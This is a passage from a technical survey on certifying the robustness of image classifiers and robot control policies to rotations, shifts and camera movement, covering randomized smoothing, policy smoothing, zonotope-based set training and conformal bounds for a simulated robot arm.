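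Fischer and colleagues offer two remedies. The first estimates E on training images, so that it holds for a new image with a stated probability, such as 99%. With this estimate, they certified that 91 of 100 maliciously rotated MNIST digits had the same, correct label as the unseen original. The second starts from the rotated image and computes, for each pixel, an interval that contains its value in every original that could have produced that image. In their example, if the angle was between 23° and 26°, one pixel of the original must have had a value between 0.73 and 1.

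### Certified accuracy, and what came after

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, extended smoothing to transformations that have no convenient formula, such as zoom blur. They train a network to imitate the transformation, in the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

where F₁ encodes the parameters θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum into the transformed image. During the vote, the program adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the parameters and noise with standard deviation σ₂ inside the network. The second noise covers the part of the transformation that does not compose. If D is the largest size of that part, and F₁ is linear, the certified radius is

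(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M), with M = √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²)

When D is 0, this is the ordinary formula. With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, increasing D from 0 to 0.1 raises M from 2 to 2.24, so the radius is 11% smaller for the same probabilities.

The table compares the three methods on rotation. Each figure is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified.

| Method | MNIST, ±50° | CIFAR-10, ±10° | CIFAR-10, ±30° | ImageNet, ±30° |
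|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 82% | 37% | 22% | 16%, random angles only |
| TSS | 97.4% | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| GSmooth | 95.7% | 65.6% | not reported | not reported |

Fischer and colleagues' figures are from after they corrected a programming error in the conference version. Their ImageNet result is smaller, and its guarantee is also weaker because they estimated the blur from a few random angles instead of bounding it over the whole range. TSS was the first method to certify a useful share of ImageNet against every rotation in such a range. When Li and colleagues ran DeepG for comparison, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images at ±10° and 10.6% at ±30°. Newer deterministic methods are much faster, but large images remain difficult for them.

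GSmooth does slightly worse than TSS on rotation, probably because TSS uses a bound made for that transformation, but GSmooth can certify against effects that earlier methods could not handle. On CIFAR-10 it certified 44.6% of images against zoom blur and 39.7% against rotational blur, the smear a camera produces when it turns during an exposure. These certificates depend on a bound on the imitating network's error, so they share a weakness with proofs that replace the camera with a learned generator.

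*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) focuses on combinations of transformations. Its method computes numerically how fast the vote can change as the parameters change, which avoids deriving a new formula for each combination. On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 46% of images against shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction combined with a change in brightness, compared with 2% for TSS. For shifts alone, they report 49% for their method and 28% for TSS. The comparison for shifts alone needs caution because Li and colleagues had reported 50% for TSS at distances up to 100 pixels, using a hundred times as many votes. The method covers only resolvable transformations, which excludes rotation with interpolation. It also certified only 9% of images against shifts of up to 25 pixels combined with a moderate change in contrast, which Korzh and colleagues attribute to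 too much smoothing.

### A camera that moves through a scene

Moving or turning a camera changes the perspective, so no program can produce the altered views from one flat image. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues applied both kinds of vote to this problem for image classifiers. Their camera motion smoothing (2022) draws random camera movements, projects a three-dimensional model of the scene into an image for each, and votes over the results. Their pixel-wise smoothing (2023), which is closer to TSS, projects the scene at selected camera positions, votes over pixel noise at each, and bounds how far the images in between can differ.

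Both methods, like the Gaussian-splat methods, need the geometry and colours of the scene, which they usually take as a dense cloud of coloured points. They place far fewer restrictions on the network, which can be as large as the user is able to run. This is an advantage over AbstractRender, which had to cut a circular camera path into more than 60,000 pieces to certify a ResNet. However, the certificate is probabilistic and applies to the vote rather than to the network itself.

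Voting over camera movements is also difficult in practice for a robot. A program can shift an image that the camera has just recorded, but producing the view from 5 cm further left requires a current model of everything in front of the robot. Voting over pixel noise requires the scene model only for the proof, which engineers can carry out in advance.

### From a class label to a policy

For a policy with discrete actions, the vote works as it does for a classifier and gives a one-step certificate. If the action is continuous, the program can take the median of the policy's outputs. By the same formula, after a slip of length γ the median stays between the Φ(−γ/σ) and Φ(γ/σ) percentiles of the original outputs. With σ = 10 pixels and a slip of 5 pixels, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the middle 38% of the steering commands lie within 2° of each other, the median command cannot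 move by more than 2°.

Voting over shifts makes the decision nearly invariant to the position of the scene in the image. This is useful when the camera has slipped, but not when an object has moved. In CartPole, the cart must not run off the end of its track, so its position in the image matters. With random offsets of 10 pixels, the policy makes almost the same decision for cart positions 3 pixels apart, so it can't respond precisely to where the cart is. In Pong, the ball, paddle and walls all shift together, so a policy can still choose the right move from their relative positions.

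The underlying policy must also work on shifted frames. The ordinary Pong agents that Korkmaz tested got the minimum score after a shift of two pixels, so a vote among copies shifted by 10 pixels would combine wrong actions. The vote might still have a large majority, and therefore a large certified radius. Training on randomly shifted frames is the obvious remedy, and Li and colleagues train their classifiers on transformed or noisy images for this reason.

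Voting over randomly transformed copies of an image can improve accuracy even without extra training or a certificate. Fischer and colleagues took standard classifiers, ignored the interpolation error, and took a vote of each classifier's predictions over 1,000 random rotations of the image. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by the worst of 100 random angles within ±30°, accuracy rose from 26% to 85%.

### Reward over a whole episode

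If every action in an episode is certified, the total reward is guaranteed too. A single uncertified action breaks this guarantee, because the policy may meet different states afterwards. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead certifies the total reward directly and allows individual actions to change. This suits a game like Pong, in which many single moves hardly matter.

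The attacker perturbs each new observation and can adapt to everything that has happened so far. The Euclidean norm of all its perturbations taken together can be at most B, and it may save this budget for critical moments. As a defense, the policy adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ to each new observation.

The standard proof fails here. It relies on the attack moving the centre of the noise distribution while leaving its shape alone. An adaptive attacker can make its second perturbation depend on the noise in the first observation, and this distorts the joint distribution of the two. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting nevertheless gains the attacker nothing in the worst case. The most damaging attack that the theory has to allow for spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. If the undisturbed policy reaches some reward with probability p,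 then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

A policy that wins 90% of its games without an attacker therefore wins at least 78% against one whose budget is half of σ. The calculation is the same as for the shifted image, but applied to the whole game instead of one decision. For games with more than two possible scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to the probability of reaching each score threshold and combine the results into a bound on the average reward. They estimate the probabilities by playing 10,000 games in advance.

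The tests covered CartPole and Mountain Car, where the policy receives a few physical quantities, and the Atari games Pong and Freeway, where it receives 84 × 84 pixel greyscale images. In Pong and CartPole, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents got under attack. The Pong test stopped after the first point, about 100 time steps, and the Freeway test after 250 steps. Kumar and colleagues found that, for a full game of Pong, the certificates do not scale with the length of the game.

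CROP (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker a separate budget for each frame and can certify single actions as well as reward. To certify an action, it averages the network's scores over noisy copies of the frame, rescales the averages to between 0 and 1, and uses them in the radius formula in place of vote shares. Good actions often have similar scores, which makes the radius small. If the two best averages are 0.60 and 0.55, the radius is only 0.06σ. To certify reward, CROP can either smooth the whole episode or search the tree of actions an attacker could cause.

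These results all concern pixel noise, and their budgets are far too small to cover a geometric change. In the example of the 50-pixel pole, a sideways shift of one pixel can change the image by a distance of 10. If a slipped camera shifts 100 frames this way, the total distance is 10 × √100 = 100. A policy that wins 90% of its games is guaranteed to keep winning a majority only while B is below 1.28σ, so σ would have to be at least 78 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is too much noise for any policy to recognize anything.

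### Reward with a slipped camera

A certificate for reward under shifts or rotations would have to combine these two lines of work. The argument below is an inference from the published theorems and does not appear in any of the papers discussed here.

The theory looks almost ready for whole-pixel shifts. Kumar and colleagues' proof treats the game and the policy together as a black box that receives the sum of the attacker's perturbation and the random noise. That sum could be a two-number offset by which the program shifts the frame, rather than an image, provided that shifts compose. The budget B is then a distance in pixels, accumulated over the episode.

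For a camera that slips once and stays put, this budget is still needlessly large, because it grows with the square root of the number of frames. A slip of 2 pixels over 100 frames uses B = 20. With σ = 10 pixels, a policy that wins 90% of its games without the slip is guaranteed to win only 24% with it. Drawing one random offset at the start of the episode and applying it to every frame works better. The result then depends on a single total offset, so the ordinary one-image theorem applies to the whole game. If the policy still wins 90% of undisturbed games under this scheme, it is guaranteed to win 86% with the same slip, however long the game lasts. This guarantee does not cover a vibrating camera.

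The edges of the image are less of a problem if the camera records a wider picture than the policy needs, because the program can then apply the offset by moving the crop window. Two moves in a row are exactly equivalent to one move by the combined offset, as long as the window stays inside the picture. A normal distribution occasionally produces an offset that is too large, but the designer can count those cases as losses, as Fischer and colleagues do with excessive blur.

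Rotation is harder to certify. Following TSS, one would play many games at each of a set of camera angles, adding pixel noise to every frame, and certify a total perturbation budget B at each angle. Moving the camera to an angle between two of these has the same effect as an attack that adds the difference between the frames at the new angle and at a certified one. Because this difference depends on the state of the game, the proof needs Kumar and colleagues' theorem for adaptive attacks, even without a real attacker.

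If the difference is at most M per frame, the total over T frames is at most M√T, which has to stay below B. An episode of 100 frames would therefore need sampled angles about ten times as close together as a single image does. The bound M would also have to hold for every frame that could occur in the game, including frames not in any recording. One could derive M from a simulator's rendering code, but with a real camera one would have to estimate it from samples, which adds another probability of error to the guarantee.

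### The cost of a vote

Smoothing shifts computation from analyzing the network to running it. When Fischer and colleagues tested the simple vote over 1,000 rotations on a machine with two graphics cards, each decision took about 1 second for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.4 seconds for an ImageNet image. Most of that time went into rotating the images. This is too slow for a controller that acts ten times a second. Full certificates take even longer. For TSS, they usually take up to 200 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image. Policy Smoothing is an exception because it adds noise once to each new observation and runs the policy once per step. It runs its thousands of evaluations before deployment.

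The certificate also covers only the vote, so an engineer who deploys the plain network to save time has no guarantee. The vote may perform worse than the network, and how much worse depends on the kind of noise. On ImageNet, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly. TSS's vote over shifts reached 72.6%, but its vote over pixel noise, which the rotation certificate needs, reached only 46.2%. Random shifts leave a photograph's content intact, whereas pixel noise strong enough to cover the gaps between sampled angles destroys much of the detail.

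The confidence level is the easiest of these problems to fix. If each frame's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an episode of 500 frames has up to a 39% chance of containing at least one false certificate. Cutting the chance for each frame to 0.0002% brings the episode's total back to 0.1%. With 1,000 unanimous votes and σ = 10 pixels, this reduces the certified shift only from 24.6 to about 22 pixels.

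## A robot arm whose camera has shifted

Randomized smoothing usually needs many runs of the network for each decision. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, keep a policy that needs only one run per decision. They retrain it so that a small camera shift changes its commands less, then use test runs to compute a probabilistic bound on the remaining change.

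Their policy controls a simulated robot arm and learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of training to reinforcement-learning agents, but these receive physical quantities such as height and speed instead of images.

A fixed camera can shift because its mount slips or warms up. Huang and colleagues rotate the camera that views the scene by up to 1° about each of three axes and move it by up to 1 mm along each. For an object 1 m away, turning the camera sideways by 1° moves the object in the image about as far as sliding the camera 17 mm, so most of the change comes from rotation. These shifts are small compared with the errors in *VersaCamVLA* (2026), which tests errors in the camera pose supplied to a robot policy and classes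 random errors with a standard deviation of 2 in rotation and 20 in translation (apparently degrees and millimetres) as moderate.

### Starting after the image encoder

The policy has two parts. An encoder converts images from the scene camera and a wrist camera into 1,024 numbers. A smaller network computes the next ten commands from these numbers, measurements of the arm's position, and a code for the task. Six of the seven values in each command move or turn the hand, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper.

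To bound the commands directly, a verifier would have to pass a set of images through the encoder, a ResNet18 with far more neurons than the second network. The relaxation error from all those neurons would accumulate. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) gives this accumulation as the reason such methods scale poorly. *From Points to Sets* (2026) does pass sets through a small encoder, but the encoder's input is the 16-number state of a quadrotor carrying a load.

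Huang and colleagues start the set after the encoder. They add a linear map, which they call the bottleneck, that compresses the 1,024 numbers to 32, and train it on images rotated by up to 5° and shifted by up to 8 pixels. Then they freeze the encoder and the bottleneck so that later training cannot change either.

Next they measured how much a camera shift changes the 32 numbers. They compared images from the normal and shifted cameras in 180 states, using 120 states to set a limit on the change and 60 to check it. They set the limit at 0.240 standardized units so that in about 95% of states, none of the 32 numbers changes by more than that. The verifier therefore starts from a box that extends 0.240 on either side of each number. This measurement would go out of date if the encoder were still being trained.

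The compression was necessary. When Huang and colleagues trained with a box around all 1,024 numbers, the best policy completed its task in only 50% of runs with the camera in its normal position, and stricter width targets reduced success to zero.

### Zonotopes

The verifier represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, called generators, where each weight β can take any value from −1 to 1:

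Z = { c + Gβ : every β is between −1 and 1 }

The columns of the matrix G are the generators. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis, and more generators give slanted shapes. Unlike the star sets used for the taxiing aircraft, a zonotope has no constraints linking its weights.

The three-neuron network from the sliding-bar example can show how a zonotope passes through a network. Suppose its two inputs are now bottleneck numbers that each vary independently between 0.5 and 1.5:

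- z₁ = 1 + 0.5β₁
- z₂ = 1 + 0.5β₂

The first layer computes z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Such a layer is affine, meaning that it only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the verifier can apply it to the centre and the generators without any error:

- z₁ + z₂ = 2 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂
- z₁ − z₂ = 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂

The sum lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference lies between −1 and 1, where the ReLU bends. For an input range from l to u that includes zero, the verifier multiplies the input by λ = u/(u − l), adds μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and allows an error of up to μ in either direction. Here λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25. The error gets a new weight, β₃:

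h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25β₁ − 0.25β₂ + 0.25β₃

The output is the first neuron minus the second:

a = 1.75 + 0.25β₁ + 0.75β₂ − 0.25β₃

The half-width is the sum of the absolute coefficients, 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the computed range is 0.5 to 3. The true range is 1 to 3, and interval propagation would give 0 to 3. The zonotope gives a tighter range than intervals because both neurons depend on the same β₁ and β₂, whose terms partly cancel when the verifier subtracts.

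Huang and colleagues changed the second network to suit this calculation. They replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs, which cause no error when the input stays on one side of zero. They also chose a form of normalization that becomes part of an affine layer once training has fixed its statistics. The network uses flow matching, in which it computes a change v(x) and adds it to its current vector x. Many flow-matching policies repeat this step, but this one does it once. The verifier uses the same weights for x and v(x), so it does not count the uncertainty in x twice.

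### Training on the width of the output

Koller and colleagues introduced set-based training, in which the size of the output set is part of the training loss. In Huang and colleagues' version, the loss is

imitation error + λ · max(0, ρ − r)

λ is a penalty weight, unrelated to the ReLU slope above. The width ρ is the largest half-width of any command value, divided by the overall size of the normal commands, and r is its target. The program raises λ while the average ρ exceeds r and lowers it otherwise. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics card.

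The penalty can make the commands less sensitive to the bottleneck numbers and the network easier to bound. In the example, adding 1 to the second neuron's input would keep that input between 0 and 2. The ReLU would then cause no error, β₃ would disappear, and the half-width would fall from 1.25 to 1. This would also alter the actions, so the imitation error limits how far training can take such changes.

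Adversarial training, the main alternative in the study, searches the same box for the point that changes the commands most and penalizes the change at that point. Its loss does not penalize the relaxation error. Huang and colleagues then ran a stronger search inside the box and divided the verifier's half-width by the largest change the search found. The median ratio was about 16 after set-based training and about 1,200 after adversarial training.

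Even so, the deterministic bounds are too loose to be useful. Their half-widths are about 1.7 to 3.3 after set-based training, while LIBERO's standard controller accepts only values from −1 to 1, so even the tightest bounds allow almost any command. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues report therefore comes from sampled camera shifts, and the zonotopes serve mainly as a training signal.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

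Wendl and colleagues add a width penalty to the DDPG algorithm, which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the future reward of each action. During training, the program surrounds each state with a box of possible measurements, passes the box through the actor as a zonotope, and penalizes the logarithm of the width of the resulting set of actions. An optional version also passes this set through the critic and penalizes the range of the critic's estimates.

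The tests covered two simulated quadrotors, a pendulum and a vehicle that must steer around an obstacle. The agents receive two to six physical quantities, and their networks have two hidden layers with 64 and 32 neurons. Wendl and colleagues know the equations of motion, so they can compute closed-loop reachable sets and derive a guaranteed minimum reward.

Verification succeeded for the set-trained agents with measurement errors up to nine times as large as for the other agents. Adversarial training helped against the attack used in training but did not improve the guaranteed reward over standard training. The table gives the time to verify one navigation agent with four tools.

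| Verification tool | Standard agent | Set-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4 s |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 s |

The benefit is therefore not specific to zonotopes. Training on sets does reduce performance somewhat when measurements are accurate. One set-trained quadrotor, for example, flew more slowly and reached its target height later.

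A fixed-size measurement error models a moved camera poorly, because the same shift can change different images by very different amounts. However, Huang and colleagues' bottleneck could provide the box for an image-based DDPG agent, since the actor would receive only 32 visual numbers. Neither paper tests this combination.

### A bound from 200 test runs

Conformal calibration uses a list of measured errors to set a limit that a new error will probably not exceed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that it works with any data distribution and any model, however poor. The one requirement is that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this requirement.

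For the robot arm, each case consists of one starting arrangement of the scene and one random camera shift. Huang and colleagues calculate the bound as follows:

1. They take 16 states recorded in advance from runs with that starting arrangement.
2. In each state, they compute the policy's commands with the normal camera and with the shifted one.
3. They record the largest difference in any movement or rotation value over all 16 states. This is the score of the case.
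4. They repeat this for 200 cases, sort the scores, and use the 199th smallest as the bound.

With n cases and an allowed error rate α, the position in the sorted list is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 200 and α = 0.01, this gives 201 × 0.99 = 198.99, which rounds up to 199. If a new score joins the 200 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 positions. It exceeds the bound only if it takes one of the last two, which has a probability of 2/201, or just under 1%.

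Huang and colleagues call the bound the reachable-action radius. A 99.9% radius would need at least 999 cases, because with 200 cases the formula requires the 201st smallest score, which does not exist.

The score leaves out the gripper command, which works almost like a switch and which Huang and colleagues record separately. If a camera shift made the gripper drop the bowl early, the radius would therefore not increase unless the shift also changed the arm's movement.

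### Results on one task

The main experiment uses task 3 of LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The arm has to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close it. Huang and colleagues started from the same pretrained policy and continued training it in four ways, each with three random seeds. One way penalizes differences between the policy's commands for the normal and shifted views. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a similar idea to train a larger robot model.

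A policy that ignored the camera would have a radius of zero, so Huang and colleagues also require a policy to complete the task in at least 85% of runs, both in 50 runs with the normal camera and in 50 with shifted cameras. The table gives the 99% radius in command units.

| Training | Median | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based training | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 |
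| Adversarial training | 0.138 | 0.173 (failed) | 0.138 | 0.114 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.191 | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 |
| Consistency between views | 0.201 | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 |

The adversarially trained policy for seed 1 failed the 85% requirement, so only seeds 2 and 3 allow a fair comparison with set-based training. On those seeds, the radius from adversarial training was 1.22 and 1.48 times as large as the radius from set-based training. Set-based training also gave the smallest radius on every seed at the 90% and 95% levels. On 100 further cases, 99% to 100% of the scores stayed within the bound.

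A radius of 0.111 is about 6% of the controller's range from −1 to 1. The comparable bound computed with zonotopes had a median of about 1.9, which is about 17 times as large.

The set-trained policies narrowly met the 85% requirement. Huang and colleagues had used the same runs to choose which version of each policy to keep, so they repeated the test with new starting arrangements. All three policies passed again, but one completed the task in 43 of 50 runs with the normal camera, the minimum needed to pass.

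In a separate comparison, policies trained on rotated and shifted flat images had an average radius of 0.301. Training on images from cameras that had really moved reduced it to 0.171, and adding set-based training reduced it to 0.101. About two-thirds of the total reduction therefore came from the change in training images, without set-based training.

### Results on ten tasks

On all ten tasks, Huang and colleagues also compared set-based training with training on rotated and shifted flat images, using one seed. On nine of them, the radius was smaller with set-based training, and the median ratio between the two radii was 2.03 across the ten tasks. But on seven tasks neither policy met the 85% requirement, and a radius for a policy that often fails is hard to interpret.

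On task 7, for example, the radius fell from 0.430 to 0.084, the largest improvement, but success with the normal camera fell from 78% to 48%. On task 0, the radius fell from 0.132 to 0.048 and success from 60% to 30%. These policies may have become steadier partly by responding less to visual information needed for the task.

The set-trained policy met the requirement on tasks 2, 3 and 5, while the comparison policy met it only on task 3. Set-based training reduced the radius from 0.147 to 0.089 on task 2 and from 0.163 to 0.050 on task 5. On task 3, it increased the radius from 0.250 to 0.293, the opposite of the main result. The ten-task comparison kept the version of each policy with the lowest validation loss, whereas the main experiment kept the one with the narrowest output set among those that met the requirement. This difference may explain the task 3 result, though with one seed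 the reversal could also be due to chance.

### Camera shifts beyond the bound

The radius covers a random camera shift, not every shift within ±1° and ±1 mm, so it may not hold against an attacker who chooses the camera's pose. Six numbers describe a shift, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. All six exceed half their limit in only one case in 64, or about three of the 200 calibration cases, and they all exceed 90% of their limit in one case in a million. If the policy fails only at such extreme combinations, the calibration runs will almost certainly miss the failure.

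Even without an attacker, the errors can be concentrated in a few robots. A real camera that slips usually stays in its new position, but the 99% guarantee assumes a new random pose in every run. One robot with an unlucky pose could exceed the bound in run after run, while most others never do. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes this kind of guarantee as average-case rather than worst-case. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee exactly the stated coverage for each individual condition.

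The 99% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the bound from a particular set can cover less than 99% of new cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss this separately as training-conditional coverage. With 200 independent runs and no tied scores, there is about a 40% chance that the bound covers less than 99% of new cases and a 9% chance that it covers less than 98%. More calibration runs would reduce this variation.

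The bound also depends on conditions staying the same. If a mount loosens over several months, the shifts will grow and the old scores will be too small. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a similar example where the data become more variable over time and coverage falls below the stated level. New lighting or a different bowl could have the same effect even if the camera stayed within its limits.

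Finally, the radius does not describe where the arm goes. Huang and colleagues compare commands only in the 16 states, which they recorded in advance by running two reference policies with the normal camera. The radius therefore leaves out feedback, in which a changed command changes the next images. LIBERO's commands are small movements from the current position, so errors can also add up. Ten commands that are each wrong by 0.1 in the same direction shift the arm's target as far as one full-strength command would. The test runs with shifted cameras include this feedback, but they measure only how often the task succeeds and do not bound the arm's path.

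### From camera poses to the bottleneck

A deterministic certificate would need to link every allowed camera pose to a command. The zonotope calculation already provides the last part of this link by proving a bound for every point in the bottleneck box. Nobody has proved that every camera shift within ±1° and ±1 mm leads to a point inside the box. The limit of 0.240 is a percentile of measured changes, and some real shifts produce larger changes. For one of the three seeds, the bottleneck numbers left the box in at least one state in 24 of the 100 test cases.

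Without that proof, even a tight bound on the second network cannot rule out a dangerous command from an allowed pose. Huang and colleagues conclude that a deterministic map from the set of poses to the bottleneck set would bring their result closer to an end-to-end guarantee. Such a map would bring back the problem that the frozen encoder avoided, because a verifier would have to bound the images from every allowed pose and pass those bounds through the ResNet18, although it would need bounds on only 32 outputs.

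The experiments on Gaussian-splat scenes suggest how much computation this could take. Splitting three rotation angles that each span 2° into pieces of about 0.006°, the size used in the airplane test, would give about 43 million combinations. At one second per combination, verifying a single state of the scene would take about 16 months, and that excludes any movement of the camera along its three axes.

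Another approach is to sample poses on a grid and prove a limit on how quickly the bottleneck numbers can change between them, much as TSS does for rotated images. This would avoid passing sets of images through the encoder, but the limit would have to hold for the renderer and the encoder together and cover sudden changes when one object starts to hide another.

Even with a proved map, the bounds on the commands would have to be much tighter, and the certificate would still cover only one step. A closed-loop certificate would also need bounds on how the arm, bowl and drawer move and touch each other. LIBERO runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator, and Wendl and colleagues report that existing verification tools do not yet support the complex dynamics of MuJoCo benchmarks.
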